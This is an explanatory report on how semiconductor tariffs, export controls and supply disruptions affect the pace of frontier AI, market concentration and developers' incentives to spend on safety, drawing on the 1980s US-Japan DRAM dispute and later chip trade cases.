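# How semiconductor trade shocks change the pace of frontier AI and developers' incentives for safety

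## What is a semiconductor trade shock, and how can it reach an AI developer?

A semiconductor trade shock is a sudden change in the price or availability of chips, or of the inputs used to make them, caused by a tariff, an export control or a supply disruption. These shocks can affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because it runs on large numbers of specialised processors. A few mostly American companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop these models, and other companies, mostly in East Asia, make the processors. A government that taxes or bans part of the trade between the two groups can change how fast AI advances and who takes part. It may also change how much care developers take, though this is harder to establish.

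### Compute and its uses

Compute is the computing power available to a developer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects, so a customs office can tax them and an exporter can refuse to ship them.

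Analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Real performance can differ from these specifications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million.

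Developers use compute for training, experiments and serving users. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Experiments include trial runs, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for customers. The final training run is a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and serving users. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

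A developer that loses a tenth of its compute must choose where to cut. Serving models to customers brings in revenue, and the company will protect its final training run above all. Experiments are the largest flexible use of compute, and safety research and testing draw on the same pool.

### From a design to a data center

Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon design the chips that provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI data from January 2026. None of the three companies manufactures its own chips.

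That work goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs by printing circuits on silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44 percent in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies making their own chips. The most advanced nodes, the finest manufacturing processes, matter more for AI, and TSMC does about 90 percent of fabrication at those nodes. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest patterns from one supplier, ASML of the Netherlands.

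The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of HBM revenue, and Micron of the United States had most of the rest. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion at Samsung and $7.6 billion at SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

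Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Taiwan had 90 percent of advanced packaging in 2024, excluding the assembly of high-bandwidth memory itself, according to an analyst in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows*.

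Contract manufacturers, mainly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then build the packaged chips into servers, many of them in Mexico. The United States imported $86 billion of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico in 2025, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. About 80 percent of the chips the country imports arrive inside other products, so a tariff on bare chips alone would miss most of them.

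The chain ends at the data center, which the developer often does not own. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies like these.

The order of the steps matters when something breaks. A foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, as Epoch AI models it, with the memory already in hand. Since a chip needs all three components, output follows the scarcest:

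chips shipped = min(*L*, *H*, *P*)

where *L*, *H* and *P* are the numbers of chips for which there are enough processors, memory and packaging slots. Losing a tenth of *H* costs a tenth of output when memory is the scarcest input, and may cost nothing when it is not.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory since then, probably through 2027. Processors were less of a constraint. The four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced wafers, so they could outbid phone makers for more wafers. This is becoming harder as Nvidia's next generation moves to TSMC's crowded 3-nanometer lines.

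### Three kinds of shock

A tariff is a tax that a country charges on goods entering it. An export control forbids the sale of a product or service to certain buyers abroad, or requires a license for it. In a supply disruption, an event such as an earthquake, a blockade, factory contamination, or a shortage of a gas or metal stops production or shipping, no matter how much buyers are willing to pay. The categories overlap, since an export ban on a raw material is also a supply disruption for the factories abroad that need it.

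All of them reach a developer as a higher price, a limit on quantity, a delay or uncertainty, usually in some mixture.

The effect on price is the easiest to calculate. CSIS estimates that chips make up about 54 cents of every dollar spent on an American data center, and that the country imports about 60 percent of the chips it uses. A 25 percent tariff on all of those imports would therefore add about 8 cents to each dollar (0.54 × 0.60 × 0.25) if buyers bore the whole cost. The existing American tariff on certain advanced chips exempts those meant for US data centers. CSIS's headline figure for a 100 percent tariff, $1.4 trillion through 2030, looks too high because it equals the entire chip bill, as though every chip were imported. A technology trade association paid for the CSIS brief. Even an 8 percent increase would be a large expense for a developer on the scale of Anthropic, which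 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

An export control limits quantity, so a buyer it blocks cannot legally buy at any price. A tariff or disruption can also limit quantity when factories are full. The current memory shortage shows the effect, although demand from AI caused it and no trade measure did. Global revenue from DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the volume shipped grew only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint research reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint's analyst observes that customers have stopped haggling over price and now compete to secure supply. Most new factories will not open until 2028, so for now higher prices mainly determine who gets the memory and add very little to supply.

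A problem at a single step can delay production. SK hynix had trouble qualifying its newest memory, HBM4, with customers in 2026. According to TrendForce, this pushed mass production into the third quarter, and the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary memory in the meantime. A customs hold or a license review would also cause delay. Because of lags in the supply chain, a developer might not notice a stoppage at the foundry for about four months.

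Uncertainty about trade policy affects companies before any rule takes effect. A company that suspects a tariff will soon go away has little reason to change foundries, which is slow and expensive, and CSIS expects most companies to stay with their current ones for that reason. Others order early to guard against a shortage, and if enough of them do, they can cause one. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the tight supply in older manufacturing processes to television and computer makers ordering ahead of need.

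### Whom a shock hits, and for how long

Some shocks affect every developer. A stoppage at TSMC would hurt Google, which designs its own chips, nearly as much as the companies that buy from Nvidia, because both depend on TSMC's factories. Other shocks affect only a few developers and may help the rest. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024. American export controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. The controls explain only part of this change, because the designers' own demand was also rising fast.

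Even a shock common to all developers affects them unevenly. In *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 박 (2026) reports TrendForce figures showing that long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, so buyers of the other half bear more of each increase. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (I-Connect007) reports that Nvidia booked wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google and others were slower to secure critical parts. A developer that rents computing power on a fixed-price lease is unaffected until it needs more capacity or the lease ends, and then it faces the new price all at once.

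How long a shock lasts matters as much as its size. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of compute grew at that rate and all deliveries stopped for one quarter, the stock would end the quarter about a fifth smaller than without the shock. If factories then returned to their planned output without making up the lost chips, the gap would shrink to about 8 percent a year later, because so many newer chips would have arrived. A lasting shock slows the growth itself, so the gap keeps widening.

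How companies respond to a trade shock depends on how long they expect it to last. A new American chip factory takes over three years from permit to first production, so a company wouldn't build one to avoid a tariff it expects to last a year. But large customers that expect a shortage to persist have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. A developer that expects a long shortage might also switch to another designer's chips, move its data centers abroad or work harder on algorithms that need less compute.

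### Pace, concentration and safety effort

This report considers three outcomes. Pace is how fast the most capable models improve. Concentration is the extent to which a few companies hold the compute and the ability to build such models. Safety effort is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer puts into making a model safe and testing it.

A shock that reduces the total supply of AI chips need not reduce every developer's supply. One Epoch AI researcher estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A rich developer can therefore meet a shortage partly by outbidding other users of AI chips. Its pace might barely change while smaller companies fall behind.

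Safety effort is the least obvious of the three, because it depends on what a developer stands to lose. The safety tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by making a model safe. In an invented example, a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and the accident would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The month is worth $1 billion to society (2 percent of $50 billion) but only $100 million to the developer, so a company that cares only about profit may skip the testing if it costs more than $100 million.

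If the nearest rival is a year behind, customers will mostly wait, and a month's delay for testing might cost the developer $50 million in sales, so it runs the tests. If a rival has an equally good model ready to release, customers leave and the same delay might cost $400 million. The developer then skips the tests, though society would still gain from them, especially since much of the $400 million would go to the rival rather than be lost.

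The tax is not always positive. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and a company that risks lawsuits or a ruined reputation bears more of the damage itself. The problem is worst for precautions that customers cannot see and that guard against harm to other people.

A chip shock can make a developer more or less willing to take time for testing. Higher compute prices make testing more expensive. The shock also narrows or widens the gap between rivals, and the results of formal models of AI races depend largely on that gap. The leader risks little by delaying a month if an export control leaves foreign competitors a year behind, but the same delay is risky if a disruption wipes out the leader's advantage in compute.

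## What did earlier trade disputes over chips do to prices, firms and innovation?

Most of what economists have measured about shocks to the chip trade comes from a 1980s dispute between the United States and Japan over DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Within two years the dispute led to dumping cases, price floors, a market-share target and punitive tariffs. A severe shortage followed in 1988.

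American companies introduced DRAM commercially in 1970 and led the market for most of that decade. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), their share of world sales fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. Irwin was on the staff of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, where economists doubted the American chip makers' case, and his account tends to share their doubts.

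### The dumping cases

Japan restricted chip imports until the mid-1970s, and its government then paid for joint research on the mass production of memory. According to Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993), the quotas and the largest subsidy had ended by 1980, and chip prices in Japan and the United States were nearly the same. But Japanese companies kept investing, and in the boom year of 1984 they more than doubled their spending on chip factories. Demand collapsed that autumn. Micron, a small memory maker in Idaho, cut its price sharply in October, and rivals in both countries followed.

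American memory producers lost $2 billion in 1985–86, and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. The Japanese chip makers were mostly divisions of large electronics groups, which could cover the losses. Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor announced in 1985 that they would stop making DRAM.

The American companies took two legal routes. One was antidumping law, under which the Commerce Department decides whether a foreign company sells in the United States at less than "fair value", and the International Trade Commission decides whether those sales injure the domestic industry. If both say yes, importers pay a duty equal to the gap. Micron filed a case in June 1985 against Japanese 64K DRAM (the number gives the capacity in thousands of bits). In September three larger companies filed one on EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power.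 In December the Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and larger DRAM without waiting for a company to complain, the first time the government had done so.

The department found an average dumping margin of about 21 percent on 64K chips, and its preliminary margin on the larger chips averaged about 40 percent. It compared American prices with a "constructed" value, its own estimate of production cost plus a profit of at least 8 percent, so the margins do not show that anyone was selling at a loss. Only one Japanese company supplied verifiable profit figures for its 64K sales in early 1985, and it had earned more than 8 percent. The trade commission voted 4–2 that imports had injured the industry. Anne Brunsdale, who dissented, pointed out that Japan's share of American DRAM consumption had fallen from 29 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985, which is hard to reconcile with an import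 surge.

The other route was a complaint under Section 301, a law that lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that Japan's market was still closed to American chips in practice. It could not name any current Japanese rule that kept them out, and pointed instead to past policy and the low American share of sales there.

### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

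Negotiators settled the cases on 30 July 1986. Japanese companies would not sell below minimum prices in the United States, and Japan's government would monitor their prices in other countries. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from 8.5 percent to slightly above 20 percent in five years. The wording was ambiguous about whether this was a promise, and the two governments disagreed about it.

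The Commerce Department set a separate minimum price for each Japanese producer, based on costs the producer reported every quarter. According to Flamm's reconstruction, the floor for one quarter equalled projected cost in the previous quarter, which was itself based on actual cost in the quarter before that. Because memory costs fall fast, this lag made the floors high. If a company's unit cost falls by a third a year, a floor equal to last quarter's cost is about 11 percent above this quarter's cost, so the company could not sell even at its current cost. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that by ignoring this decline the floors harmed American industry more than Japanese industry.

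The first price floors nearly doubled the American price of a 256K chip by late September 1986. Chips stayed cheap in Asia, and there were stories of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and smuggling them into the United States by car. Irwin reports that about 25,000 chips fit in a trunk, so a price gap of $2 a chip made one trip worth more than $40,000. The next quarter's floors were lower because they used better cost data.

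Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to order companies to raise prices, but it could urge them to produce less and could delay their export licences. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in output. The American industry association, which had asked for higher prices everywhere, then complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages.

The White House decided that Japan was breaking the agreement, and on 17 April 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. It tied $135 million of this to continued dumping in third countries and $165 million to slow progress on market share. Officials mostly picked goods that Americans could easily buy from other suppliers, so the direct cost to consumers was small. The tariffs mattered because they made Japanese companies take MITI's requests seriously.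 Washington lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November, after prices outside the United States had risen, and kept the rest until 1991.

The market-share target took longer to meet. The foreign share was still 13.4 percent in early 1991, then reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992 and fell to nearly 18 percent by mid-1993. Irwin attributes the gradual rise to MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American sales presence in Japan.

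### The price rise of 1988

Memory prices for a given level of performance fell by more than a third a year on average between 1974 and 1996, according to figures in *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. But the contract price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Prices on the spot market, which serves buyers without contracts, roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

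From late 1987 to late 1989, American contract prices for DRAM stood well above the price floors, so the floors did not directly cause the high prices. Flamm gives three possible explanations, which can all be partly true. Producers may have misjudged demand and the progress of their own factories. The cuts in output and investment that MITI urged in 1987 may have left too little capacity. The Japanese companies, which made most of the world's DRAM, may also have agreed to keep prices high.

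The timing fits the capacity explanation well. A new memory factory took a year to 18 months to build and another six months to a year to work properly, so a company that postponed a plant in early 1987 lacked its output in late 1988 or 1989. MITI's pressure on output mattered little by then, because factories were running near full capacity to meet a recovery in computer sales. Its pressure on investment reportedly continued into 1988.

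EPROMs, the closest thing to a control group, also had price floors under the agreement, but their prices showed no such jump. Irwin attributes this to market structure, since American companies had never left EPROMs and the Japanese share was much lower. The computer boom raised demand for EPROMs too, so the comparison suggests that the floors alone did little harm and that the damage came from restricting the output of a group of sellers with few rivals.

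It is hard to prove that Japanese chip companies colluded in 1988, when nobody had spare capacity. There is more reason to suspect it in 1989, when demand weakened and they cut output while prices were still far above the floors. When Flamm asked one executive why he did not cut his price to sell more, the man pointed through the window at a rival's headquarters and said his neighbour would cut his price too. Another source described meetings at which managers from the main chip companies each held the same printout of everyone's output and capacity, with no government official present.

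People argued bitterly at the time over whether American policy had created this cooperation or merely revealed it. The industry association held that Japanese companies had started coordinating in 1985, once American rivals withdrew. Flamm replies that their export cuts followed pressure from Japanese politicians that July, and that most of the American withdrawals came later. An earlier private attempt in 1981 had collapsed within months when Oki and Mitsubishi stopped cooperating. By early 1990, a chip executive had told an American official that the Japanese producers had "moved from competing for market share to market sharing". On this evidence, the companies learned to cooperate through the agreement, or at least gained the information and the habit from it.

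### Who gained and who lost

Japanese memory makers gained the most. Market analysts estimated their 1988 profit on 1-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion. Texas Instruments and Micron, the only American companies still making DRAM for sale in any quantity, also did well. Memory provided as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years.

South Korean companies were outside the agreement and could sell at the higher price without restraint. According to Flamm, their share of 1-megabit production rose from 2 percent in 1987 to 15 percent in 1989, while the share of the five largest Japanese producers fell from 78 to 45 percent. Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because leaders lose share as a chip generation matures and others catch up. But Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were making large investments, and the high price helped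 pay for them.

The U.S.-Japan semiconductor agreement raised memory prices for computer makers outside Japan. Its price floors did not apply to sales within Japan, so Japanese computer makers had cheaper memory than their foreign competitors. Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 2015) goes as far as to call the American electronics industry "crippled". A rough calculation from Hufbauer and Elliott, cited by Irwin, puts American consumers' losses at $1.2 billion, only about 2 percent of what the country's computer makers shipped in 1989. American chip producers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, so about 70 percent of what consumers lost went abroad. The agreement added some 2,300 jobs in American chip making. By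 another rough calculation, it eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for each job it saved in memory.

Computer makers were slow to oppose the price floors. The big electronics association included chip companies and could not agree on a position, so in early 1989, when the shortage was already a year old, the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby. The chip and computer lobbies later worked out the compromise adopted in the 1991 renewal of the agreement, which dropped the price floors but kept the market-share target.

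The price floors did not bring American companies back into the memory business. In 1989 several of them planned a joint DRAM factory called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 when large buyers such as Apple and Sun would not commit to buying from it. Intel and others did better with microprocessors, whose sales grew more than 20 percent a year from 1988 to 1992, while memory sales grew about 7 percent. Irwin concludes that losing the memory business pushed American companies into more profitable designs. The agreement was meant to keep them in memory, so this result owed as much to luck as to strategy.

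The effect on innovation is hard to see. New DRAM generations had arrived every three years since 1970. After the 1-megabit chip of 1985, the 4-megabit chip took four years, the only gap that long in Irwin's list, and the 16-megabit chip took only two. The 1987 restraints may have caused a delay, but the industry had made up any lost time by 1991. Protected companies also had more money available, but nobody has shown how much of it they spent on research.

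### Learning by doing

Trade measures on chips can outlast themselves because production teaches. Early in the life of a memory chip as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty. Engineers trace the faults and adjust the process until the failure rate can drop below 10 percent. Economists call the resulting fall in cost learning by doing, and describe it with a curve:

*c*(*Q*) = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

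Here *Q* is the number of units produced so far, *c*₁ is the cost of the first, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage drop in unit cost each time *Q* doubles. A 20 percent rate means *b* is about 0.32, and ten doublings of *Q* cut unit cost to about a tenth of its starting level.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average learning rate of about 20 percent for DRAM chips, meaning that production costs fell by about that much each time cumulative output doubled. It used quarterly shipments by every company that sold DRAM on the open market, covering seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. The commonly quoted earlier figure of 28 percent came from a simple comparison of average chip prices with total output for 1964–75, which is weak evidence about any particular chip or company. Japanese companies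 learned no faster than others. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country.

Later research suggests that companies learn less from producing more chips than earlier estimates implied. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects when it accounts for companies making several products at once, with the largest gains early in a chip's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning to deliberate work on yields rather than to output itself, which would mean that a company cannot learn simply by producing more.

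An invented example shows how a temporary tariff can have lasting effects. Company A, behind a tariff, makes 2 million chips while its foreign rival B makes 1 million. Each company learns a third as much from a chip its rival makes as from one of its own. A's effective experience is then 2 + ⅓ = 2.33 million chips and B's is 1 + ⅔ = 1.67 million. At a 20 percent learning rate, A's unit cost is about 10 percent below B's. A still has that advantage when the tariff ends, and can use it to undercut B and extend its lead.

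But the advantage shrinks to about 2.5 percent if A and B each make another 5 million chips, and a new generation arrives every few years. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven cases, and only weakly. Learning can therefore prolong the effect of a trade measure by a few years, but it doesn't explain why American companies stayed out of memory for decades. NMB Semiconductor of Japan entered DRAM in the mid-1980s with virtually no experience. The American companies stayed out more because of the cost of starting again and the better business they had found elsewhere.

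Learning also changes what counts as a fair price. Each chip a company makes lowers the cost of later ones, so selling early chips below cost may be profitable. Flamm built a model of this and fitted it to the 1-megabit chip. Each company chooses its factory capacity at the start of the chip's life and then decides how hard to run it, taking its rivals' output as given. In his preferred version, price is below average cost for about the first third of the chip's life, though no company is trying to drive out a competitor. Antidumping law treats sales below average cost as suspect, so all of these companies would come under suspicion.

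Flamm then modeled a cartel formed after the companies had built their factories. The final price rises from $3.77 to $9.37 a chip. Over the chip's five-year life, consumers lose $31.5 billion and the cartel gains only $4.5 billion. Much of what consumers lose goes to no one, because factories stand idle and companies that make fewer chips learn less, which keeps their costs higher than necessary. Flamm regards the figures as an upper limit, since real cartels restrict output imperfectly and face outside competition. They still suggest that when a shock restricts output in an industry that learns by producing, buyers lose much more than sellers gain.

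The best-known study of protection in memory chips is a 1988 simulation by the economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman. They fitted a model to the rivalry over 16K DRAM in 1978–83, then opened Japan's home market in the simulation. Japanese producers became uncompetitive both at home and abroad, because they lost the protected sales volume that had lowered their costs and made them exporters. Yet Japan as a whole lost from protection, because its chip buyers paid more in higher prices than its producers gained.

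Flamm's objections give some reason to doubt this. Under ordinary competition, the Baldwin–Krugman model had room for only two companies in the whole industry, so Baldwin and Krugman had to assume unusual reactions among rivals to get a realistic number. They also misread the 28 percent learning curve, which made learning too weak in their calculations. Correcting only that error makes the number of companies even less realistic. Flamm instead assumes that experience builds up separately in each factory rather than across a company. The market then has room for nine to fourteen companies, close to the real number, and simulated prices track actual ones reasonably well.

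The choice of assumption matters for policy because, if each factory learns only from its own production, a protected home market mainly lets a company build more factories that learn no faster than a foreign rival's. The Baldwin–Krugman result is then much weaker. Engineers disagree about how much plants learn from each other. IBM reported that its American and German plants shared every improvement almost at once, while a study of Japanese producers found that learning carried over only partly from one plant to another.

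### Four later cases

Micron filed another antidumping case in April 1992, this time against South Korea. The Commerce Department's preliminary dumping margins, which relied on information from Micron itself, were 87 percent for Samsung and 52 percent for Goldstar. Korea offered to monitor its export prices, reduce its chip tariff and buy more American chips if the United States suspended the case. Micron objected, and the United States did not accept the offer. After the Korean companies supplied their own cost data, the final margins were 0.74 percent for Samsung, 4.97 percent for Goldstar and 7.19 percent for Hyundai. Duties this small could not have changed much, and the months of uncertainty before the final ruling were probably the bigger shock. Irwin notes that Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer within a few years.

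The 2003 duty was much larger. The United States ruled that government-backed rescues had subsidised Hynix, the former Hyundai chip business, and set a duty of about 44 percent on its memory. The European Union set one of about 35 percent. Neither duty applied to Samsung. Hynix supplied American customers from its Oregon factory, which the duty did not cover, and sold more of its Korean output elsewhere. It later became SK hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory. A duty on a single seller of a standard product mostly changes who supplies whom, because the seller and its rivals can swap customers.

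In July 2019, amid a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Korean memory production continued, although Japan supplied most of the world's high-grade output of all three and many people had expected a halt. Licences came through slowly, and the chip makers had stocks and found other suppliers.

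Of the materials Japan restricted, hydrogen fluoride saw the largest change in trade. Korean imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020 as Korean producers improved their own. Photoresist for the most advanced chips is much harder to copy, and Korean imports of it from Japan held up. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but its hydrogen fluoride makers did not automatically regain their old business. The restrictions therefore hurt Japan's own exporters most when Korea could develop substitutes, and achieved little otherwise.

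Of the later cases, only Huawei's involved a near-total loss of supply. In May 2019 the United States required American companies to obtain a licence to sell to the Chinese telecommunications group. Huawei kept operating because it designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them, and it built up stocks. In 2020 Washington extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American equipment or software, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei, which had been the world's largest phone seller that spring, sold its budget brand, Honor, in November, and its total revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021.

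Losing Huawei's business did little harm to other companies. Huawei had provided roughly an eighth of TSMC's revenue, but TSMC still grew by about a quarter in dollar terms in 2021 because Apple and others took up the capacity. Rival phone makers picked up Huawei's customers. Huawei kept its research budget at around 140 billion yuan while its sales shrank, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC. It also invested in AI chips, whose present quality is covered in a later section. The controls set Huawei back by about three years in phones and gave SMIC a large customer that had nowhere else to go. A company without Huawei's cash would probably not have recovered.

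### Cold War controls

CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 until 1994, was the longest effort to deny technology to a rival. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing throughout. It chose in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers and later copied Intel processors, which kept it at least one generation behind. Restricted technology often leaked through. In the 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public in 1987.

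It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Central planning gave factories little reason to adopt new products, and Soviet industry had trouble mass-producing even chips it already had designs for. The record is consistent with controls slowing a weak competitor. It is weaker evidence of how controls would affect a country like China, which has competitive private companies and a large export industry.

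### What carries over to AI chips

In each of these disputes, the size of the effect depended on whether buyers could find other suppliers and how long that took. Korean memory makers found other sources of hydrogen fluoride within months, while computer makers in 1988 had to wait for someone to build a factory. While buyers wait, sellers who still have chips collect the extra profit, whichever government's policy caused the shortage. That profit also funds new entrants, as it did Samsung, so a trade restraint tends to weaken the sellers who first profit from it by adding competitors.

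Trade lawyers and companies also find ways around trade restrictions. In 1986 Motorola agreed to buy unfinished memory chips from Toshiba and assemble them in Malaysia, so the price floors did not apply to them. Japanese producers opened factories in the United States for the same reason. Any forecast that assumes trade routes stay the same will overstate a shock's effect after a year or two.

The analogy between DRAM and AI chips is weakest on the seller's side. DRAM was a commodity, and buyers could easily replace one company's chip with another's. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of sellers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. In Flamm's figures, the 1-megabit DRAM market stood at 0.11 in 1989, about the same as a market with nine equal companies. Nvidia alone, with over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, would contribute more than 0.36.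 Its customers have also written their software around its chips, so switching to another designer takes work. High prices therefore help a new entrant much less than they helped Samsung.

Nvidia also differs from the memory makers of 1985 in having high profits, so it could absorb part of a tariff to protect its sales, whereas a company already losing money could only pass the tariff on to customers or leave the market. Production experience, which made the memory disputes last, builds up mostly at TSMC, which makes chips for both Nvidia and its main competitors. If a tariff or control moved orders from Nvidia to Google's chips, TSMC would keep learning at much the same rate. Protection would shift that learning only if it moved production to another foundry, such as SMIC.

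High-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM with three main makers, is the closer parallel. A cut in output by any one maker would hurt buyers as the Japanese cuts did, and the present memory shortage, though it has other causes, gives some idea of how prices would respond. A shock is worse for these buyers because switching suppliers takes longer, even when another supplier has stock to sell. A computer maker in 1988 could use any company's 256K chip, but an AI chip designer must test and approve each supplier's high-bandwidth memory before using it.

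## How much does the pace of frontier AI depend on the supply of chips?

A computer maker that ran short of memory in 1988 sold fewer machines. An AI developer that runs short of chips sells less and also does less research, because it needs the same kind of chip to build its next model.

The most direct use of compute is training. Models trained with more compute are more capable, and this has held over many orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, though better algorithms also contributed to that gain.

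Most research compute goes to experiments, and chips also run the AI systems that now do part of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, AI completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

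Developers also use chips to earn revenue, which they spend on more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled in the next quarter to about $6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### How much comes from better algorithms

Developers also learn to do more with the compute they have. Researchers measure this software progress by how much the training compute required to reach a given capability falls each year. If a new method halves the requirement, the developer's effective compute doubles.

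*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the gain in software efficiency at about three to four times a year. Counting post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback and practice tasks, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, though there is little data after 2024. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for about 42 percent of the growth in effective compute at the threefold rate and about 60 percent at the tenfold rate. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an even split, which is about as good a guess as the data allow.

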